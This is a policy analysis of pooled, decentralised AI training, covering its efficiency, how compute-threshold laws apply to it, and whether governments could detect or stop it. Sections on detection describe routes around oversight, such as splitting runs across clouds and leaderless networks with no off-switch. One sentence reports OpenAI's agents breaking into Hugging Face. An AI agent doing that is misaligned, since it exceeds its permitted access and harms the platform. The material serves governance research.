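Pools have also been slow to benefit from the progress so far. Covenant-72B scored about as well in 2026 as LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, with more than half the compute. If the compute needed had fallen sixfold a year for two and a half years, about 1% of LLaMA-2-70B's compute would have been enough. The comparison is rough, because exam questions capture only part of a model's ability and the efficiency penalty accounts for some of the difference. Still, the pool clearly fell well short of the best practice of its time. The 8.6-billion-parameter winner of the later Bittensor contest beat Covenant-72B on most tests, which suggests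 that better data and training choices could have achieved much more.

### The optimists and the sceptics

Long, whose company Pluralis builds pooled training systems, argues that pools should be compared with companies on total computing power rather than cost. Customers switch easily to whichever model is best, so the best model attracts most of the use, and its developer can spread a high training cost over that use. An inefficient pool could therefore compete if it assembled more computing power than any company. He argues that mining networks have already done this. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts.

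Electricity is a fair way to compare networks whose chips do different work, but that lead has shrunk fast. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026. OpenAI expects to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027. Long also concedes that volunteers never came close. By his figures, Folding@home's peak was about one-hundredth of what Meta was buying in a single year.

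The mining comparison therefore depends on payment. Ethereum paid its miners about $20 million a day shortly before it stopped using them. Anthropic spends more than five times that on compute and infrastructure. A pool funded by a training coin as successful as Ethereum would still have a much smaller budget than one leading company, and it would need investors willing to hold the coin.

A single run is more affordable. If a pool of data-centre chips needed twice the compute of an ordinary run, matching an ordinary run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $500 million in rent, equal to 25 days of Ethereum's payments. This is the optimists' best argument that the gap is not too large, but it applies only to a pool that rents or owns data-centre chips. A sponsor with $500 million could get twice as much training by putting the same chips in one building.

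Long thinks spreading the machines out would save money. They need no industrial cooling, which he puts at about 40% of a data centre's running costs, and their owners can place them next to cheap power sources too small for a data centre, such as landfill gas generators. This could work for small professional operators, but people who pay household electricity prices can spend more on power alone than it would cost to rent equivalent H100s.

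Macrocosmos has better evidence on the engineering than on the economics. Its Orion-100B test and Pluralis-8B make it hard to argue that the internet is too slow for pooled training on well-connected machines. But both runs used far fewer machines than a frontier run would need, and neither relied mainly on ordinary gaming PCs with ordinary connections.

*You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026) presents pooled networks as a third competitor that is closing in on the United States and China. Growth up to 2025 supported that view better than growth since then. Brukhman also commented on a draft of Long's essay, so the two are not entirely independent sources.

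A better argument for the pools, drawn from the companies' own data, is that improvements after pretraining, especially through reinforcement learning, now account for much of what leading models can do. Generating the attempts that reinforcement learning trains on is the kind of work that home computers do best. According to figures from Kaplan's article reported by 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, 0.904 and 0.902, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A pool that started from a good open-weight model could skip pretraining, the most communication-heavy part of training, and concentrate on the later improvements.

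The graphics cards still have to hold the model, which rules out most gaming PCs for anything near the size of the best open models. Besides computing power, reinforcement learning needs training environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. Anthropic runs thousands of them, and a pool would have to build or borrow something comparable. INTELLECT-2, the largest pooled attempt so far, barely improved on its starting model.

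The sceptics' strongest argument is that few would want to pay for pooling. Epoch AI points out that frontier companies can afford more efficient data centres, so they have little reason to train over the internet. Marin suggests that the same is true of open projects that are given a few racks of chips. That leaves pooling to people who can't get a data centre or don't want to depend on one.

Long replies that a pool can start with small, specialised models instead of frontier ones. These would be useful in themselves, such as speech recognisers adapted to one voice, and could attract more machines. The rental marketplaces show some demand for this sort of work, but most of it runs on one card at a time, so customers have little need for a pool that trains models together. Epoch AI nevertheless expects pooled runs not to trail very far behind the frontier, as methods and hardware improve.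 Covenant-72B's scores suggest that pooled training is around three years behind ordinary open models and further behind the best.

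## Would a pooled run fall under laws based on training compute?

The pooled runs so far are too small to fall under the strictest rules. Covenant-72B, the largest, used about a twentieth of the compute that triggers the European Union's heaviest duties, and about a two-hundredth of the American thresholds. A volunteer pool the size of Folding@home's at its peak might cross the European threshold, and its organiser would then most likely be responsible for meeting those duties.

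### Why laws count compute

Legislators who want to regulate the most dangerous models without burdening everyone else can use training compute as a measure before there is a model to test. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, because they have to plan for the chips. Compute is also a rough guide to ability, since models trained with more of it predict text better and can usually do more.

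Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add three practical advantages of using training compute as a threshold. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the details of the model. The threshold is hard to evade because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it usually gets a weaker model. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold spares developers with little money.

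In a pooled run, training compute is a poor guide to how much the organiser spends. With 280,000 volunteers' cards, a project could perform more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days under favourable assumptions, while the volunteers paid for the hardware and electricity. Even if the organiser spent $10 million a year, a hundred times what a typical volunteer science project spends, it would still be tiny compared with the companies these laws are aimed at.

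### The thresholds

The EU AI Act has the lowest threshold for serious duties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Lighter duties, mostly about documentation and copyright, apply to all general-purpose models and usually start at 10²³ FLOP under the Commission's 2025 guidelines.

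California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All developers of such models must publish some information about them and report serious safety incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million need a full safety framework. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluded models below the compute threshold to address opponents' concerns.

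New York's legislature used the same 10²⁶ threshold in its RAISE Act in 2025. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress is still considering its own rules. The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, also starts at 10²⁶ and places heavier duties on developers with large revenues and large AI budgets. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, released a revised version in November. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

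| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lighter duties | 10²³ (guideline) | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million in annual revenue, for the heavier duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within three years, for the heavier duties |

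California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training. If legislators wrote the standards that broadly, they could cover the organiser of a pool of any size. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) reports that the governor-elect has promised to work on the recommendations from January.

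### Where pooled runs fall

The laws are based on how much arithmetic a run performs, so the estimates below for future pools do not deduct the efficiency penalty. They assume 100 days of training at 5 to 30% utilisation.

| Run or pool | Compute performed (FLOP) | Highest threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | None |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² | None |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
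| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| 26,000 volunteers' cards | 0.2–1.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 280,000 volunteers' cards | 0.2–1.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²³, or 10²⁵ at high utilisation |
| 1% of the world's consumer GPUs | 0.2–1.1 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or just over 10²⁶ at high utilisation |
| A fleet the size of Ethereum's | 1.5–8.8 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B's pool would have needed more than four years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at the pace of its training rounds. Volunteers could reach it sooner only if volunteer computing surged again to the scale of spring 2020 and they had much better internet connections than most homes have.

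A pool that crossed a threshold would have a weaker model than a company that used the same amount of compute. Even in the most favourable case, the work of the 280,000 cards is equivalent to only 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre. The EU would presume systemic risk for the pool's model but not for an equally capable one trained in a data centre. The pool's organiser could use this to rebut the presumption.

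The compute count is also less certain for a pooled run. Covenant AI had to estimate its token count, and some of the work its participants submitted went unused. Neither SB 53's definition of a frontier model nor the FRONTIER Act's mentions discarded work. This uncertainty hardly matters for a run at a twentieth of the threshold, but it could determine whether the laws cover a run near it.

Pools that start from someone else's model are harder to classify. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only by using more than a third of the original's training compute. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the total used to train Covenant-72B. A pool could therefore do a lot of reinforcement learning on a strong open-weight model before it counted as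 a provider.

How much compute a pool's reinforcement learning is counted as using depends on which steps are included. In INTELLECT-2, counting only the training updates, and not the generation of the attempts the model learns from, would leave out about four fifths of the compute. The EU counts broadly, since an explanatory recital in the AI Act includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning along with pretraining, as Heim and Koessler point out.

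### Who would be responsible

Under the AI Act, a provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark, even if the model is free.

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a consortium develops a model, its coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself may be, depending on the case. The Commission wrote this with known partners in mind, and it is less clear how it applies to strangers who join a pool anonymously and leave when they like.

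For the runs so far, the coordinator is the obvious candidate for provider. The Pluralis-8B run needed Pluralis's own machines. Covenant AI had less control over the hardware, but it chose the model's design and training text and announced the result. Under the guidelines, merely hosting the finished weights for download doesn't make a site's owner a provider. Someone who lends a graphics card almost certainly isn't one either, because they neither direct the development nor publish the model.

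These laws are harder to apply to a network that keeps running after its founders leave. When Covenant AI left Bittensor, other participants took over its subnets. The contest that followed has no single developer, because each winner builds on the previous winner's model. If every winner used less than a third of the original model's training compute, it might be that none of them would become a new provider, however much training the model accumulated. A regulator could take a stricter view under the guidelines.

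Among the American texts, the FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. The word "initiated" fits a coordinator well. SB 53 has similar wording but also refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A coordinator who owned no chips might argue that the volunteers had used the computing power, each of them far too little to count. This argument seems weak, because AI companies also train on rented chips and are still generally considered responsible for the training.

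Even a coordinator responsible for the run would often escape the heavier American duties. No pool described so far has an organiser with close to $500 million in revenue. The FRONTIER Act counts AI spending as amounts "paid or incurred", which would leave out volunteers' own electricity bills. A paid pool could meet the spending test, since renting a fleet the size of Ethereum's for a hundred days would cost about $1.2 billion, but its organiser would also need $50 million in revenue. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, had a revenue test even for the basic category of frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill dropped that test, so a pool without income would still be a frontier developer above 10²⁶.

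### Open-source models

Most pools intend to publish their models, and the AI Act exempts providers of free, open-source models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if someone sells or otherwise monetises the model. It is debatable whether a network monetises its model if it gives the model away but pays its contributors in a tradable token.

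The exemption ends at the systemic-risk threshold, where pools would have the most trouble complying. A coordinator can't secure machines in thousands of homes the way a company can secure its data centre, and under data parallelism each of those machines holds a full copy of the model. Publishing the weights at the end makes theft less of a worry, but contributors could still copy the model before anyone had finished testing it.

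### What the count misses

Training compute was a better guide to a model's ability when these thresholds were drafted. Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, estimates that pretraining then accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Companies now do far more reinforcement learning, which at least at first brought much larger gains than pretraining for the same compute. OpenAI's o1, probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, while GPT-4o had scored 48%. The extra training likely took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

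SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute. But they weight every FLOP equally, so a model can become much more capable with only a small increase in that total.

Some other training compute can go uncounted. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Rules usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the larger one. But the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Developers also train separate reward models to score a model's attempts, and Epoch AI notes that current rules don't count this training either.

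Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They wrote that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model. The advice was reasonable in 2024, but it looks out of date now that reinforcement learning is such a large part of training.

Better methods also make any fixed threshold less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls three- to sixfold a year, lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ makes up for only 15 to 25 months of progress. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because it requires the regulator to consider improved efficiency when reviewing the threshold every two years but allows the regulator only to raise it.

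### Should the threshold be lower?

Anthropic now thinks that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss some capable models. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said so on 4 December 2026, after the company disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than that, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). He also said that, because the rules relied on this threshold alone, they did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53.

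The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June instead proposes a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria at least annually, and a test of capabilities might eventually supplement the compute threshold. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. The proposal is somewhat more credible because it would bring more of the company's own models under regulation.

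For small developers, the money test matters more than the compute threshold. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $25 million, which is within reach of a start-up or a well-funded university project. Marin, the open 535-billion-parameter run, is already at about a quarter of that compute. Neither Marin nor a volunteer pool would have any duties under Anthropic's proposal. The EU's rule has no money test, so both would have to meet its full set of duties once they crossed 10²⁵ FLOP. Hiring people to test a model and assess its risks could easily cost more than coordinating the volunteers.

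A drawback of the money test is that it exempts a pool however capable its model is. This seems acceptable while pools are years behind the leading companies. It would be harder to defend if efficient methods let a pool without revenue train a dangerous model, which by then might also fall below the compute threshold. backslashN has a similar worry about international agreements, many of which assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to matter.

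Other measures have problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. This would treat pools more fairly, since wasted compute doesn't lower the loss, but Kaplan points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to what regulators care about, but they require a trained model and skilled testers. Epoch AI also suggests regulating whole organisations instead of single models, which would work for OpenAI or Anthropic but not for a pool with no organisation behind it.

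This is why Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter. They argue that crossing a threshold should lead a regulator to look at a model, and that closer tests should then determine which safeguards it needs. It is acceptable for a filter to be wrong fairly often if a mistake only requires the developer to notify the regulator and run some basic tests. Under this approach, a pool's coordinator would file a short report at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the expensive duties would apply only if tests showed that the model was dangerous.

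## Could governments detect, limit or stop a pooled run?

Governments could find and stop any large pooled run like those so far, because each had a public organiser and the biggest runs relied on data-centre chips. A network of gaming PCs with nobody in charge would be much harder to stop, but no such network has trained a large model. Stopping one might require controls inside every graphics card, and the expense and loss of privacy would be far greater than today's pools justify.

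### Why regulators watch chips

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Anyone can copy a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model, but a chip is a physical object with a limited capacity. Computing power is therefore detectable, excludable (whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it) and quantifiable. A small number of companies also control the supply of the best chips. Gaming cards share only some of these properties:

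| Property | Data-centre AI chips | Consumer GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Thousands of chips in one large building | One card in an ordinary home |
| Excludable | A cloud company can turn a customer away | Anyone can buy a card, and about 200 million are already in use |
| Quantifiable | Providers record who used how many chips and for how long | The world total is known to within a factor of two, but not who owns the cards |
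| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes, but this gives control only over new cards |

The 280,000-card pool in the base case would draw about 36 megawatts, roughly as much as a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, including cooling. Officials could find the supercomputer from satellite images or its power contract, but the pool's power use would be spread across 280,000 household electricity bills, adding only a little to each.

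The concentrated supply chain is the one property that clearly carries over, since Nvidia has about 94% of the market for separate graphics chips. But if cards last three to six years, a rule for manufacturers would take about that long to reach most of the cards in use.

### What pooling could undermine

Kryś and colleagues describe four problems that training outside large data centres could cause for regulators:

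- **Wider spread of capabilities.** More groups could train and own capable models. This would matter most if the companies that now publish open-weight models stopped doing so.
- **Weaker detection.** Regulators could no longer assume that every large run happens in one of a few large buildings.
- **No off-switch.** In a fully peer-to-peer network, machines coordinate directly with one another and replace any that drop out. A government would have no company or central server to order to stop.
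- **Split runs.** A developer could divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough of it to report.

The lack of a way to shut down a pooled model could be a bigger change than the release of open-weight models. Someone who downloads a large model today still needs expensive data-centre chips to run it for many users, so a government can act through the companies that own those chips. A peer-to-peer network that both trained and ran models would remove that option. Kryś and colleagues write that people who build pools recognise the problem but have no clear solution.

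Split runs use rented data-centre chips, so they have little to do with volunteers. Cloud companies could detect them by sharing information about their customers, though Kryś and colleagues think this work is progressing too slowly.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, the physical detectability of the largest runs "could erode within a decade". Ansari gives no calculation for that timeframe, and at recent growth rates pools would need about 13 years to catch up.

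The warning also applies to large companies, which already spread runs over several of their own sites. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research the governance of computing power, think fears about this are overstated. They argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough chips for a frontier run, however many buildings they use. That is reassuring about companies, but it doesn't settle the question for a pool with hundreds of thousands of owners.

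### Why today's pools are easy to find

A volunteer pool has to recruit in public. Folding@home reached 280,000 graphics cards through worldwide publicity, and an AI project would need at least as much publicity to recruit as many. Officials would hear of it from the news, probably months before it was large enough to matter.

Every large run so far has also had a named organisation behind it, such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis or Covenant AI. These organisations publish their plans, show progress on public dashboards and often pay contributors. The whole Pluralis-8B run depended on Pluralis's own machines, so a government could have stopped it by ordering Pluralis to switch them off.

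The largest pools used hardware that existing monitoring tools cover. Anyone who rented a server for Covenant-72B, for example, left a record with the provider. Ansari rates monitoring cloud billing records as usable now. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to disguise their training.

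Governments can find today's pools because their organisers publicise them. An unannounced run on home computers would be harder to detect. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to identify decentralised training as an unanswered research question, and none of the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's review would reliably detect it on gaming PCs.

### What could make them harder to stop

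A future network might have no coordinator. Bittensor's subnets continued after Covenant AI left, so closing that company would not have ended the project. But there is no sign of a large pooled run there since, so the network may have lost the ability to organise one.

Smaller runs may also produce dangerous models as training methods improve. On optimistic assumptions, the 280,000-card pool could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP models in two to three years. It would still have to recruit very publicly, but a pool of only a few thousand cards could attract much less attention. Epoch AI concludes that pools limit which models governments can regulate, at least where enforcement depends on training happening in large data centres.

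Reinforcement learning could bring that point closer, because most of its computing needs little communication between computers. Heim and Pilz's reassurance is mainly about pretraining, and Transformer notes that a shift to reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder.

Stopping a run also doesn't remove what it has already produced. Participants in a data-parallel run could keep their full copies of the model, while those in a pipeline like Pluralis's would be left with unusable pieces. For regulators, how a pool divides its model may matter more than how many people take part.

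### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Sastry and colleagues, the rules focus on data-centre chips and make exceptions for consumer-grade ones. They warn that gaming cards are becoming fast enough for the uses the rules were meant to prevent.

Stricter controls on the best gaming cards would do little to limit pools. Cards with 24 GB of memory or more provide only about 10% of the world's consumer computing power, and controls wouldn't remove the ones already sold. Export controls are also meant to keep computing power out of particular countries, but a pool can recruit everywhere else and then publish its model, which people in those countries can download.

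Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to matter, because low-communication training changes how developers can use chips without reducing the number they need. They suggest paying more attention to memory speed and the links between chips inside one machine. That focus would affect pools of servers like Covenant-72B's far more than pools of gaming PCs, which usually have one graphics card each.

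### Duties for organisers and hosts

Governments could require a pool's organiser to announce large runs, test the model and stop training if ordered to. This is the cheapest option and suits existing pools. Governments could also extend these duties to rental marketplaces and to websites that host the software or the finished model.

Some proposals would also make computing providers check their customers' identities, as banks do. Ansari thinks cloud companies could soon do this, but a volunteer project might not be able to afford it. Even at $1 per check, identifying 280,000 volunteers would cost nearly three times what a typical volunteer science project spends in a year. Strict rules might also push organisers to move abroad or to build the leaderless networks that regulators fear.

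Definitions written for data centres can easily exclude pools, as an earlier American rule did. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required reports on computing clusters that were in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The 280,000-card pool would meet none of these conditions. Its combined peak is about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and a typical home upload is more than a thousand times too slow.

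### Controls inside the hardware

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, noted that large-scale training on consumer chips might be possible, though substantially slower and more expensive. One suggested remedy was to regulate the fast network switches that would connect such chips, but this wouldn't affect a pool that uses ordinary home internet. Another was to retrofit consumer chips with monitoring features, which today would mean modifying about 200 million cards in people's homes.

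Chips could instead come with built-in meters that count the arithmetic they do, or with locks that stop them working unless they receive a regular signal. Ansari reports estimates that meters for AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Gaming cards would probably take at least as long.

The political problems would be even greater. A meter in a gaming card would monitor a private person's computer rather than a company's data centre. Remote locks would also give power over everyone else's machines to the few countries that control chip production, and Ansari expects many governments to reject that. Controls like these make sense for gaming cards only if pools become far more dangerous than they are now.

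### Limits in a proposed international agreement

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people until it is safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

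The draft limits both training compute and the size of unmonitored groups of chips:

| Rule | Limit | What it would mean for pools |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring of a run | 10²² FLOP | Would apply to INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B |
| Ban on larger new runs | 10²⁴ FLOP | No pool has reached it, but 280,000 volunteers' cards would |
| Ban on large amounts of further training for existing models | 10²³ FLOP | Would limit reinforcement learning on open-weight models |
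| Registration of a chip cluster | Speed or memory of 16 H100s | Would apply to about 400 average gaming cards by speed, or 107 cards with 12 GB by memory |

Scher and colleagues chose these limits so that individuals would not break them by accident. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and matching their speed would take about 75 RTX 5090s. A single RTX 4090 would take almost three years to do 10²² FLOP of training.

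Pools would fare much worse, because the draft counts chips as one cluster if they "are networked to perform workloads together". A pool of a few hundred gaming PCs would need to register, and registered chips must be in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Runs above 10²² FLOP would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. No pool of home computers could meet these conditions, so the monitoring rules would in effect ban pools. Read literally, the wording might also cover Folding@home, which does no AI training of this kind.

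MIRI added the memory limit after studying distributed training more closely. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and force the organisers to use five times as many sites. Chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections would add to the risk of discovery. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends similar measures, along with forensic accounting. These measures should work well against an operation that needs many data-centre chips and technicians, but chip tracking would help little against a pool whose members already own their cards.

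It is unclear whether the memory limit applies to gaming cards. MIRI's summary refers to high-bandwidth memory, which current gaming cards don't have, while the treaty text refers to accelerator memory in general. If gaming cards are exempt from the memory limit, the speed limit would cap a pool at 400 cards.

Scher and colleagues don't want governments to monitor home computers, because they doubt that it is possible and consider it morally undesirable. But they assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, so the largest safe cluster shrinks at the same rate. Starting from 16 H100s, it would shrink to one RTX 5090 in about four years. To prevent this, they would restrict research into better training methods, which they concede is normally a bad idea. Without that restriction, it is unclear how a limit on cluster size could last.

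### The debate in December 2026

In Kaplan's article, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which started an argument about agreements like these. Much of the argument concerned Plan A, a proposal published earlier in the year. Its central element is a joint system for regulating AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use.

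Publishing algorithms is safe only if nobody outside the system has enough chips to exploit them. The commenter backslashN argued that frontier models now need so little compute that unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the plan assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He estimates that training a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP with the latest methods, and that later versions would take more.

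A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days takes about 39,000 H100s at 30% utilisation. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000, so such a run would be hard to hide today. But if the compute needed for the same result falls three- to sixfold a year, 10,000 H100s would be enough within about 9 to 15 months. The disclosure therefore leaves governments less time to set up monitoring, though it doesn't make monitoring useless.

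Hidden government data centres would threaten such an agreement far more than volunteers' home computers would. A comment on *additional research for plan a* cites a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is more than 130 times the peak speed of the 280,000-card pool.

Forethought makes a criticism that is more relevant to pools, arguing that unused algorithms and growing stocks of chips would let more and more companies and countries break away during the 2030s. Pools could use published algorithms too, and a treaty could not easily take back the gaming cards people already own.

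### Preparing for wide access

Governments can also accept that capable models will spread and prepare for it, for example by fixing security flaws before attackers can use them. Kryś and colleagues call for more research on this. They suggest judging pools by how much they add to existing risk. They think intervention may be unnecessary if pools stay far behind the frontier and defences are good enough.

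By that standard, pools have added very little risk so far. Covenant-72B was about three years behind ordinary open models, so anyone who wanted a more capable model could already download one. A lag that long also gives defenders time to see what a new ability can do before a pool reproduces it.

Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may remain much cheaper than any defence. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers might have the advantage for a while. These are good reasons not to rely on preparation alone, but they apply at least as strongly to open-weight models from large companies, which are more capable and reach more people.

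### What pools might be good for

Pools appeal to their supporters partly because of the features that worry regulators. Toth and Oprisa accept that computing power is a good means of controlling AI because a few companies supply it. They argue that training on consumer hardware would weaken that control and let networks of smaller actors build capable models. Kryś and colleagues say that cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few AI companies.

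Pooling doesn't guarantee this, because an organiser like Pluralis can keep control of a run, and paid pools tend to favour people who already own a lot of hardware. Still, a model that anyone may download and modify gives users some independence, even if one company organised the training. A strict limit on pools would remove one of the few ways for people without a data centre to make such a model.

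The other claimed benefit is access to private data. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, driving data and security camera recordings, which owners might let a model learn from if the data never left their machines. Countries could also train a model together without sending their citizens' data abroad. A pool could do this better than a data centre, but the largest pretraining runs have relied mainly on public text.

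It also works best when each machine trains a complete copy of the model. In a pipeline, the machine with the first layers processes the text, so owners would have to keep those layers at home and send the results to strangers. With whole copies, current software limits a gaming PC to models of about 7 to 14 billion parameters. The pools with the best claim to protect privacy would therefore train fairly small models, yet MIRI's draft would apply the same cluster limit to them as to pools training much larger ones.
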